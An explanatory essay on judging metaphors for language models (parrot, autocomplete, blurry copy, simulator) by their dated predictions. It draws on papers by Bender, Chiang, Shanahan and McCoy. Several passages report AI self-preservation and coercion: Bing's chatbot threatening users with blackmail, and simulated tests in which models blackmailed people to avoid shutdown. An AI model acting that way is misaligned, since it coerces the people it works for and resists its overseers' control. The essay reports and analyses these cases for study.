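# How to score metaphors for language models by their predictions

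## What the metaphors claim and why they are hard to score

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Hardly anyone can follow the arithmetic inside one, so people explain them with metaphors, short comparisons with something more familiar, such as autocomplete, a parrot, an actor or a blurry copy of the web. People who reason with a metaphor use it to form expectations about what the models will and won't do. These can turn out right or wrong, so in principle we could score a metaphor much as we score a weather forecaster, though this is awkward in practice.

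The chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine in February 2023 threatened users with blackmail, told them it loved them and lamented its own existence. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the bot, known as Sydney, had rattled users months earlier. In The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and neuroscientist, called it "autocomplete on steroids" and said it had no real clue what it was saying. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) described the same outbursts as role-play. Fiction is full of spurned lovers and murderous computers, and a conversation can nudge the program into playing one of those parts.

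Someone who thinks of a language model as a phone keyboard expects likely words with little coherence, while someone who thinks of it as an improvising actor expects a character who stays consistent. Yet the Bing transcripts fit both expectations, and both explanations came after the transcripts.

### From text prediction to chatbot

All of these metaphors lean on facts about training, so the facts come first. Developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. A neural network takes in a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could follow:

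$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)$$

Training software then compares this forecast with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers. The linguist Emily Bender describes the loop this way in her lecture slides (Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*). The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens, the adjustments reduce the average error.

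To generate text, we run the network on a prompt, draw a token at random according to the probabilities it outputs, add the token to the prompt and run the network again.

The arguments start with what a network must contain to predict text well. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gives the example of a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the first lines of a worked solution. Predicting the rest reliably requires a method for long multiplication. By the same reasoning, predicting many different chess games well requires the rules of chess. Bender starts from the same training loop but draws the opposite lesson, that the network has access only to the form of language, marks on a page, and not to the things people use those marks to talk about.

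The network that comes out of this stage, called the base model, continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or add four more, because exam papers often list questions one after another. Shanahan and colleagues explain how to turn this model into something one can talk to. Software alternates the user's text with the model's, and a hidden opening passage describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue.

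Developers then train the network further, in a stage called post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people, or sometimes a second language model, judge the model's answers, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind of answer the judges prefer. Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes long attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a correct result, even if no person has ever written anything like the successful attempt. "It predicts the next token" still describes how the model produces text, one token at a time, but it no longer covers everything that training rewards.

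The metaphors are older than much of the post-training that current models receive. Shanahan and colleagues say that their subject is the base model. The parrot metaphor dates from 2021 and described GPT-3 and other models of that time. Before scoring a 2021 claim against a 2026 reasoning model, a scorer has to decide whether the claim was meant to cover models of that kind.

### The metaphors in their original words

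The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system that stitches together forms from its training text, according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random, as in the random draw of each token. The paper argues, roughly, that when people talk, they intend something, rely on common ground, and keep track of what the other person thinks, but training text contains only the words they produce. On this view, a program that has learned from text alone has no meaning to convey, and readers find its output coherent because they can't help treating fluent language as if somebody meant it.

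The autocomplete metaphor has no founding text of this kind, and Marcus's phrase is one of many versions. Historically, the comparison is nearly literal, since Bender's slides list simplified text entry on phones (T9) among the uses of early language models. People who use the metaphor generally also mean that little processing goes into producing the next word. The comparison leaves that open, because filling in the number after "347 × 28 =" is also completion and requires some calculation.

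*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) compares ChatGPT to a faulty photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan and found that three rooms, of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, were all labelled 14.13 on the copy. The machine had saved space by storing only one copy of patches that looked alike. This is lossy compression, which discards information and fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang argues that ChatGPT does the same to the web, keeping the gist but losing the wording, and that its hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that chatbots produce, are compression artefacts like the wrong room sizes. He also notes that GPT-3 nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly but managed only about ten per cent with five digits, apparently because it failed to carry the one. He took this as a sign that the model had only a surface approximation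 of arithmetic. Unusually, he also named a development that would mean the analogy no longer applied.

The simulator metaphor attributes more ability to language models than the parrot metaphor does. Shanahan and colleagues credit it to a 2022 text by the pseudonymous writer janus. It distinguishes the simulator from the simulacra. The simulator is the trained network together with the loop that draws tokens from it. A simulacrum is whatever appears in the text while the loop runs, such as a detective, a rude customer or a helpful assistant. The simulator relates to a simulacrum as the laws of physics relate to a person who obeys them. The person can have goals or tell lies, but nobody concludes that physics does. On this view, the question "is the model honest?" is badly formed until one says which character is speaking. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, note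 that the simulator view explicitly assumes that language models learn models of the world, which the parrot paper denies.

Role-play is the same idea in more familiar terms. Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a part and narrows it down as the scene goes on. Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and has it reveal the answer. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. A player who had picked an object at the start couldn't do that. They concede that a chatbot with a hidden notepad could pick one at the start, which matters now that many models write out private reasoning before they answer.

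### Three obstacles

The parrot metaphor makes several claims, and they can't all be tested the same way. The parrot paper says that machine-written text has no communicative intent, model of the world, or model of the reader's state of mind behind it. If, by definition, only a participant in a shared human activity can have intent, no performance will ever bear on the first claim. Researchers can check the second by looking inside a network for a model of the world, and Kulveit and colleagues cite work that found evidence of one. Most people also take the metaphor to mean that a model can only repeat and so will fail at anything new. The paper doesn't quite commit itself to this, since it allows that a big enough model might manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. A high exam score therefore counts against the claim that a model can't do new problems,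 but not against the claim that it has no intent.

Here, a reading is an interpretation of a metaphor definite enough that we can tell what would count against it. Most public uses of metaphors are not that definite. *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, an essay by a writer who leans towards the parrot side, complains that people now use "stochastic parrot" to show which side they are on rather than to make an argument. It also criticizes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for mockingly applying the phrase to human beings. The essay calls the result unfalsifiable, since if people are stochastic parrots too, a machine can do anything a person does and still be one. The simulator metaphor is no easier to test, because its readers still dispute what it asserted.

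The written record is also thin. What a scorer would like to find is a registered prediction, a dated public statement, made before the result, of what will or won't happen. More often a metaphor's opponents supply the prediction. Kulveit and colleagues write that views like the parrot one "often predict" that text predictors can never generalise or comprehend meaning. That may be a fair summary of the mood, but it's not a dated forecast by a named person. Their own metaphor treats a language model as a relative of the brain in active inference, a theory on which living things perceive and act so as to reduce prediction error. Its most striking prediction, they say, is that plain prediction suffices for learning rich models of the world. They call this "obvious in hindsight", and the supporting experiments they cite were already out. Fitting an explanation to a known result is accommodation,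 and it should earn much less than a forecast. (The same paper does stick its neck out elsewhere: it expects models to become more self-aware as the results of their actions feed back into training. That one can be scored.)

Hallucinations show how easily a metaphor can explain a fact that is already known. Chiang finds them "anything but surprising" in a lossy copy. Kulveit and colleagues say one should expect some of them from a system that predicts text with hardly any context. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup that names France as champion, and say this is exactly what one would expect from a simulator playing a knowledgeable person in 2018. Each explanation is reasonable, but if all three metaphors lead to the same expectation, the fact that chatbots make things up isn't evidence for one over the others.

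The remaining difficulty is hindsight, because the scorer already knows how things turned out. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues wrote that a suitably prompted chatbot will play the familiar science-fiction machine that attacks humans to protect itself. Two years later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described simulated scenarios in which models resorted to blackmail to prevent their own shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs, and DeepSeek-R1, the lowest of the five models in the headline chart, did so in 79. To a scorer who knows these results, the 2023 sentence looks like an accurate prediction.

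The 2023 role-play prediction probably deserves some credit because it was public and came first, but how much is hard to say. It gave no rate, and "suitably prompted" is an auxiliary assumption, a condition the prediction needs, that nobody had spelled out. A user of the autocomplete metaphor could also point out that stories about rogue machines are common in the training text. Later results are hard to score too. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test, after Anthropic wrote new training data for the purpose. Users of the role-play metaphor can say that the company taught the model a better part, and users of the autocomplete metaphor can say that it changed the statistics. Even Anthropic, with full access to the model, began its inquiry into the cause with several plausible hypotheses. A rater who has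 only seen the 96 per cent result will find the prediction more prophetic than it looked in 2023 because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once a result is known, that it was more predictable than it was.

### Uses that predict nothing

Some uses of a metaphor shouldn't be scored as predictions. When people asked Bender how it felt to see the parrot paper's predictions come true, she replied, as recorded on a slide, "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" Much of the paper is about what developers ought to do, such as documenting their data and budgeting for that work. The same slide lists things she and her coauthors failed to foresee, including how enthusiastic the public would be about synthetic text. We can judge a warning by whether it was reasonable to give, which is separate from whether the harm occurred, partly because a good warning may prevent the harm.

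Other uses are conceptual. Bender defines understanding as recovering what a speaker meant to communicate, and meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. She then imagines a person shut in the National Library of Thailand with endless Thai text but no pictures, nothing in any other language and nobody to talk to. She argues that this person could learn Thai only by using outside knowledge, for instance by recognizing the Thai translation of a book they already know well. If one accepts the definitions and the argument, a text-only model doesn't understand language, however well it scores on benchmarks. No benchmark result could refute this conclusion, though philosophers can dispute it. That isn't a defect in a conceptual claim, but someone who says that no success could count against the metaphor can't also count failures as evidence for it. The parrot paper comes close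 to doing both, because it supports its denial of understanding partly with experiments in which models did worse once researchers removed misleading cues from the test items.

The Next Web's article on the blackmail test argues that it makes no difference to the executive who receives the letter whether the machine was playing a villain or completing a pattern. This is a moral point about harm, and it holds under either metaphor.

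For the uses that do predict something, the procedure runs in this order:

1. Collect what the metaphor's users said before the result.
2. Where they said too little, fix a reading and derive predictions from it.
3. List the failures that the reading commits its users to.
4. Look for public bets, and ask for forecasts just before new results come out.
5. Have raters grade the old statements, with precautions against hindsight.
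6. Decide whether later reinterpretations are fair revisions or escapes.
7. Compute a score for each reading and compare it with a simple rival forecast.

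## Collecting what was said before the result

A dated record lists what users of a metaphor said before a particular result came out, with the speaker, date and exact words of each statement. Without one, a scorer grades the quotations people happen to remember, which tend to be the brilliant and the embarrassing ones.

### Rules for the record

The scorer first picks a result and sets the cut-off at the day it became public. The scorer then lists the documents to search. This list should be complete before the reading starts, because anyone who keeps searching older papers for a glaring mistake will eventually find one. Finally, the scorer copies out every statement that bears on the result, including the vague ones and the ones that came true.

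The record should give both the date a claim was published and the date it was probably written, because the result may have come between them. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM" (language model). The paper was published at a conference in July 2020. OpenAI had presented GPT-3, which could often add three-digit numbers, at the end of May. Going by the conference date, the claim had already been refuted and isn't a forecast. But Bender and Koller ran their prompts in December 2019, and the latest web visit in their references dates from 15 April 2020, so they very probably wrote the sentence before GPT-3 came out.

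On 9 February 2023, Chiang predicted how OpenAI would choose the training text for GPT-4, which came out five weeks later. OpenAI had already chosen the text, since it had finished training the model the previous August. Chiang's statement still counts as a forecast because he couldn't have known what OpenAI had chosen. He remarked that very little information about GPT-4 was available.

Exact wording matters because a paraphrase can turn a hedge into a bet. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without paired translations. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence, they say they would instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A scorer who copied only the first of these sentences would wrongly record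 that Bender and Koller had agreed to give up their thesis if the programs became that accurate.

The record should also include what people failed to predict. Bender's 2023 slide on what she and her co-authors did not foresee in the parrot paper includes exploitative labour practices, pollution of the information ecosystem, and the habit of treating language models as "everything machines". Early that year, Chiang wrote that the web becomes a blurrier version of itself as people publish more model-written text. The record should therefore show an early statement about pollution for the blurry-copy metaphor and, by Bender's own account, none for the parrot metaphor. Unless that omission is recorded, someone will eventually credit both metaphors with the prediction.

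Finally, it helps to keep copies of both remarks and test prompts. Some of the best evidence about what Bender and Koller meant comes from a now-defunct chat room at the 2020 conference. The remarks survive because *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis of the debate, quotes them. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus also kept their test prompts, so they could rerun them two years later for *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022).

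### Who may speak for a metaphor

A metaphor's coiner, its well-known users and its ordinary users don't agree about what it means. Bender, who coined "stochastic parrot", has published a list of "Frequently Unasked Questions" in which she rejects common uses of the phrase. If only the coiner's meaning counts, the record will leave out many of the claims that people make with the metaphor.

The people who introduced a metaphor can object even to a sympathetic use of it. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, calls the phrase close to perfect. It argues that "parroting" is the right word because language models make statistical guesses and no conscious creature sits in the server racks. It adds that the models are clearly useful to millions of people and that calling them parrots needn't express disapproval. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, another of the parrot paper's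 authors, objected vehemently on social media. They disliked the label "AI skeptics" and said the essay got their paper's intent wrong. The writer kept the label but accepted much of the complaint about intent and changed the wording.

How the parrot metaphor scores against the progress of the past few years depends on whose claims we count. If we count only those in the original paper, the score will rest on a handful of entries, because much of the short record consists of warnings and definitions. If we count the 2026 essayist's claims, there is almost nothing to score. In a footnote, the essayist admits that they wouldn't have predicted how newer training methods have improved the models, but maintains that the metaphor still fits because the process still takes in language and puts out language. Used that way, the metaphor is compatible with any success or failure of the models. If we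 count the claims of everyone who says "parrot" and means "it can only repeat what it has read", the record includes many that have failed.

Well-known users of a metaphor fall somewhere in between. Marcus, who called Bing's chatbot "autocomplete on steroids", has made so many public claims that there is a dataset of them. But such people's opinions about AI come from many sources, and a bad forecast about, say, OpenAI's business prospects shouldn't count against the autocomplete metaphor. A reasonable rule is to include a prediction only if the speaker uses the metaphor in the same text and bases the prediction on it.

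The choice of speaker also determines which systems the metaphor covers. *on flocks* describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in which language models call tools and pass work to one another. Mitchell likewise takes the phrase to describe language models, which she distinguishes from the larger AI systems that companies build around them. An agent's success in 2026 isn't a miss for the metaphor as these two use it, but it may well be one for a user who applies the phrase to every chatbot and agent on the market.

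A coiner knows best what they meant, but they can also use a clarification written after the results to drop a claim that has turned out wrong. The clarification belongs in the record under its own date, next to the old text. The scorer should accept it if the old text already supports it, and go by the old text if that plainly says the opposite. For example, the parrot paper allowed that a large model might cheat its way through tests of understanding, so the scorer should accept a clarification that the paper never ruled out high test scores.

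The simplest protection is to keep a separate score for each group of speakers. Otherwise critics will attribute the crowd's boldest claim to the coiner, and defenders will use the coiner's careful wording to excuse the crowd. The arithmetic claim shows how the choice of speaker can change a score. Bender and Koller made it about a year before the phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared, and Koller, a computational linguist, didn't work on the parrot paper. But Bender co-wrote both papers, and her slides cite the earlier one for the point that models trained only on form have no access to meaning. The claim is a clear miss for the coiner if "the coiner" means Bender and everything she has argued on the subject, but it doesn't count if the term means only the 2021 paper. I would include it, with a note that it came before the phrase.

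### Four kinds of statement

The record contains forecasts and other kinds of statements, and a single paper can include every kind, so the scorer has to sort the record sentence by sentence.

| Kind | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Bender and Koller: meaning is a relation between expressions and the intentions they can convey | A better definition, but no test result |
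| Illustration | Bender and Koller: an octopus that has only overheard telegraph messages can't help someone fight a bear | A flaw in the argument that the story illustrates |
| Registered prediction | Chiang: OpenAI will have tried hard to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data | Evidence that OpenAI didn't |
| Claim of impossibility in principle | Bender and Koller: a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning" | One counterexample, if people can agree on what would be one |

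Definitions are easy to recognize when the authors write them as formulas. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and each pair $(e, i)$ in $M$ joins an expression to an intent that it can evoke. One may find this too narrow, but it doesn't forecast anything.

A statement can look like a registered prediction and still be hard to grade. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic's essay from the days of GPT-3, explicitly lists its predictions. It says that people will make wonderful new things with larger models, that the models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 is not, and that they will get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". Language models now do research mathematics, so the last prediction looks wrong,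 although the essay's author could reply that it concerned larger models and that much of the gain came from new kinds of training. The prediction about being "smart" is harder to grade because the quotation marks make the word's meaning less clear and there is no resolution criterion, the written rule that would decide whether the prediction came true.

A claim that something is impossible can depend on a condition that no real case meets. Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs. They say the model could not execute a program, because its data lack the necessary information. They concede that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that state what a function should return, but they think a learner would need human help to use them. *To Dissect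 an Octopus* disagrees, because after a fragment such as `assertEquals(f(x),` the next thing in the file is usually the value of f(x), so a program that predicts the next token well has to compute that value. A model trained on real GitHub code therefore can't test the claim in its strict form, because its training data include the information about program behavior that the thought experiment excludes.

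### The octopus, the bear and the sum

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well enough. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with an object, replies with a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail to pass for B at this point, if A survived long enough to notice.

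They also tried the bear example on GPT-2. When they typed in A's plea, the program returned "You're not going to get away with this!" So they wrote a scene in which a survivalist starts to give advice, and printed the first five continuations without selecting among them. One recommended punching the bear and running to the store. Another said to place the sticks over your head, after which your heart would stop. A third offered the hashtag #YouCanDoIt and turned into a news item about a grizzly. For the prompt "Three plus five equals", four continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the fifth gave no number.

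GPT-3 did better. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of the prompts through it, and it got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced sensible advice about the bear. GPT-3 suits this test because it had learned from text prediction alone, and Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Current chatbots handle both prompts easily, but they are weaker evidence. Their post-training and, in many cases, their training on images give them more than form to learn from, and Bender and Koller accept that a system with such data might learn some meaning.

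*To Dissect an Octopus* argues that the scenarios are "illustrative, not diagnostic", meaning that the prompts weren't intended as a test. The paper infers the failure from the thesis that a system that has seen only form lacks meaning, and so would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, but it doesn't specify which test. In the conference chat, Bender wrote that the point was what was missing from the octopus's input, not whether it could fool A. Koller went further and agreed that unrestricted communication "will eventually expose" a learner of this kind. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, passing a thousand tests wouldn't refute this claim, since the model might still fail the next one.

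GPT-2's answers are also weak evidence of failure, because they might reflect what it was imitating more than what it could work out. Its training rewarded plausible web text, and correct sums are only a small part of that. On the web, "Three plus five equals" may well be a line in a story, and one of the five continuations is a scene with Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*. Gwern's success with the bear is weak evidence too, since advice about bears was almost certainly in GPT-3's training text. *To Dissect an Octopus* asks readers who are unmoved by GPT-3's successes to be just as sceptical about GPT-2's failures in the appendix, which seems right.

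The record therefore lists the bear as an illustration and gives it no score. The thesis that meaning can't be learned from form is a claim about what is possible in principle, and GPT-3's correct sums don't refute it, because a correct answer doesn't show that the model has grasped anybody's communicative intent. But the sentence about arithmetic says that a whole class of systems can't do a named task, and one of those systems did it. "This problem" could mean interpreting the words as numbers, which is more than printing "eight". But the evidence given for the inability was a list of wrong answers, so right answers have to count against the claim. The miss counts slightly less because the claim was hedged with "we would argue".

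### Chiang's prediction about GPT-4

Chiang predicted that OpenAI would go to great lengths to keep text written by ChatGPT, or by any similar program, out of GPT-4's training data. If OpenAI did this, he wrote, it would unintentionally confirm that comparing language models to lossy compression is useful. A JPEG gets worse each time it is saved again, so a company that believed its model's output was a blurry copy wouldn't want to train a new model on it.

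Nobody outside OpenAI can fully check this, because the company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 doesn't disclose how it put the dataset together. According to the report, most of the text used for the base model ends in September 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so its output was missing from most of the data whether or not anyone tried to exclude it. The data could have included text from older models, such as GPT-3, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it filtered that out. The company did use model-written text in post-training. It had GPT-4 answer questions, list the fabrications in its answers and rewrite the answers without them, then used the results to train the system that grades answers. Chiang was talking about the "vast amount of text" behind the model, which suggests he meant the base model, so the fair entry is "unresolved", though he was wrong if his claim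 is read to include post-training.

Even if the prediction had come true, it would have been weak evidence for the metaphor, because people with quite different views would have expected the same thing. Someone who thinks that language models learn rich models of the world would also keep ChatGPT's output out of its successor's training data, if only because ChatGPT made more mistakes than a decent encyclopedia. The prediction is also about what OpenAI's staff would do rather than the technology itself, and they might have been cautious for legal reasons or out of habit.

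A discriminating prediction is one to which a rival view gives a clearly different probability. To see what is at stake, take some invented numbers. Say the blurry-copy view gives a 95 per cent chance that OpenAI excludes model-written text, and a rival view gives 85 per cent. If we start out undecided between the two, a hit moves us to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.85} \approx 0.53$$

in favour of the blurry copy, which is hardly a move at all. A miss would take us down to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 0.25. Chiang stood to lose much more than he could win. That was brave of him, but it also means that a hit wouldn't have been the confirmation he hoped for.

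Even a rival compression metaphor might have led to similar predictions. A week after Chiang's essay, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a computational complexity blog, suggested that language models remove the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and add fresh randomness when they generate text. Reconstituted juice needn't get worse each time it is concentrated, so someone using this metaphor might worry less about reusing generated text. They would still have reason to filter it, since no actual model captures the original perfectly.

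Chiang wrote down a better test in advance in his essay. He said that if a model starts generating text good enough to train new models, that should give us confidence in the text, and that once output is as good as input, the analogy "will no longer be applicable". He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. The views lead to different predictions here, because someone who thinks of the output as a degraded copy should find it unlikely that training on it makes a better model.

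Most of the later evidence goes against the blurry-copy metaphor. Microsoft trained its small model phi-4, released in December 2024, largely on synthetic data, which is text that other models had written or rewritten. Phi-4 outscored its teacher model, a version of GPT-4, on science and mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also trains models on their own attempts. In support of the metaphor, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the unfiltered output of the one before, rare cases vanish first and quality then collapses, much as a JPEG degrades when someone keeps resaving it.

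The difference seems to lie in selection. A checker that throws out wrong answers, or a person who chooses what the teacher model should write about, adds information that wasn't in the copy. Chiang's criterion was a company's willingness to use the text for training, and he made no exception for text that somebody had checked first. Developers have therefore met his condition, though a defender of the metaphor can still argue that the raw output is as blurry as ever. "As good as their input" is harder to judge, since the input ranges from spam to textbooks, and a scorer would have to say which of these the output must match.

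## Deriving checkable predictions from a metaphor

Few users of a metaphor have named a condition as definite as Chiang's. Many people use "autocomplete", for example, but they have made hardly any dated forecasts from it. A scorer can still work out what the metaphor implies for some task and then check the result. Any two things resemble each other in some way, so the scorer needs a rule for which resemblances to turn into predictions.

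### From a resemblance to a prediction

The philosopher Mary Hesse supplied half of a rule for deriving predictions from a metaphor in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Her example compares a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. Balls and gas molecules both move and collide, and Hesse called these shared properties the positive analogy. Colour belongs to the negative analogy, because balls have it and molecules don't. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of billiard balls that physicists can't yet place on either side. Hesse thought these were the interesting ones, because they yield new predictions.

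Phone keyboards and language models both learn from text which words tend to follow others, and use this to produce a likely next word. A simple keyboard looks back only a few words and waits for a person to choose, while a language model takes in thousands of words and can keep writing on its own. In 2020, the neutral part of the analogy, meaning the similarities not yet confirmed or ruled out, included whether a language model would, like a keyboard, do worse with things people rarely write.

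The other half of the rule comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who asked in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) what people carry over when they compare two things. Told that an atom is like the solar system, they carry over relations between the sun and planets, rather than properties such as the sun's heat and color. They prefer relations that form a connected system, especially a causal one. The sun attracts the planets and is far heavier than they are, which is why they circle it. The nucleus attracts the electrons and is far heavier too, so perhaps they circle it as well. Gentner and her colleagues later called this kind of conclusion a candidate inference. It still has to be checked, and this one is wrong, because electrons don't travel in orbits like planets.

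A phone keyboard suggests "you" after "thank" because people have typed that pair so often. If the same cause applies to language models, their answers should favor common text, even when the task doesn't depend on how common the text is. A phone keyboard also fits in a pocket, but we can't derive a prediction about language models from that fact.

Put together, the two accounts give a procedure:

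1. List the readings that people actually give the metaphor, from the weakest to the strongest.
2. For each reading, list the neutral features, with a date, because a feature stops being neutral once somebody has tested it.
3. Keep the features that a causal relation ties to the positive analogy, and write down what each one implies.
4. Turn each implication into a measurable task. Name the model, the prompt and the tools allowed, and say what result would count against the reading.
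5. Ask what a rival view implies for the same task, and drop the prediction if the answer is much the same.

For "autocomplete", the first four steps give something like this:

| Reading | What it implies for a task | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: the program writes by picking one likely token after another | Nothing about which tasks it gets right | A model that writes in some other way |
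| Middle: learning to predict text leaves a lasting bias towards common text | Among equally hard tasks, more errors where the task or the right answer is rare | Equal accuracy on rare and common versions, with enough errors for a gap to show |
| Strong: the program has only surface patterns, such as which words appear together | Failure wherever familiar word patterns point to the wrong answer | Reliable success at such a task |

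Step five removes the weak reading. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models work by predicting the next token, but argues that this doesn't limit what a finished product can do. One of its examples is GeneGPT, a language model that can query genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. All of them produced their answers token by token, so the weak reading doesn't predict the difference. Someone who falls back on it after a surprising result is correct, but can't claim to have expected that result.

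The strong reading is easy to test, and it does badly. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of invented languages whose rules contradict familiar patterns, with no sample sentences. Some of the tasks check whether a model uses the prompt's words as instructed or merely repeats them. The study collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five set-ups, including GPT-4o and a Llama base model. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The base model also shifted in the right direction, though less. A model that had learned only surface patterns should almost never follow such rules, so the result distinguishes well between the strong reading and its alternatives.

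Zimmerman and colleagues reject the view they tested, so they may not have stated it fairly. They acknowledge that they are testing what people often take "stochastic parrot" to imply, whatever it was originally meant to imply. Their result counts against using either metaphor in the strong sense, but not against the middle reading. They also found that superficial plausibility still constrained the models' writing.

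### "Embers of Autoregression"

The middle reading has had the most careful test. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked what problem a language model is trained to solve, and predicted from that which mistakes it should make. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.) They compare the mistakes to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Because they argue from the training objective rather than from the word "autocomplete", a successful prediction supports the middle reading but doesn't mean that people who say "autocomplete" predicted the result.

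Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

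The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a proposed sentence, and the second measures how probable that sentence is as text. In a cipher only one sentence fits, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But a neural network estimates the fit imprecisely and gives a few wrong sentences a value above zero. The second factor can then make one of them score higher than the correct sentence.

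One of the test messages decodes to a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 wrote "changed". To see how this can happen, take some invented numbers. Say the model rates the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and of "changed" at 0.1, and the sentence with "changed" is a hundred times as probable as text. The wrong answer then wins with a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 100}{0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.92$$

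McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do better when the right answer is probable text. They should also do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones, because models have seen too few examples of a rare task to estimate the fit well. Probable inputs should sometimes help too, but less, since networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. All three predictions are about which things are harder for a model, not which are impossible.

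The experiments covered five models and eleven tasks, such as reversing a list of words, counting, sorting and forming acronyms. Most can be done with a simple method that works equally well on common and rare cases, so a person who knew it would have little reason to do better on one than the other. To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took sentences from a news service, swapped some words for unlikely ones, and shuffled the result, which produced targets such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To vary the frequency of the task, they paired each common version with a rare one. For example, they paired rot-13, which is over a hundred times as common online, with rot-12. They also paired the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)x + 32, with (7/5)x + 31, which has no practical use.

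GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the rot-13 messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. It reversed word lists correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was probable and 53 per cent when it wasn't. It scored at least 50 per cent on cipher shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and under 3 per cent on each of the other 22. It sometimes produced a famous line instead of the correct answer, as when it decoded a rot-10 message about a university professor as "To be or not to be".

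The prediction about inputs was also correct, including its limits. For most tasks, the probability of the input made little or no difference. The big exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out and must have seen in its training data.

The middle reading can be tested against a rival view, which holds that the model has learned the decoding method but slips now and then. If the rival view is right, more steps mean more slips, so accuracy should be lowest at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps if one counts letters in whichever direction is shorter. The middle reading implies a peak there instead. Four of the five models peaked at 13, and the fifth, Gemini 1.0, scored about zero on every shift. The rival view isn't entirely wrong, though. According to The Decoder's *Language models use a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning*, a study of GPT-4,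 Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 found that the number of steps also affects accuracy when models decode step by step.

The results don't favour "autocomplete" over every other metaphor. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models text would probably be biased towards probable sentences. Someone using the blurry-copy metaphor could predict the same bias, since lossy compression keeps common things sharper than rare ones. People also show milder versions of some of these effects, but the study didn't test people.

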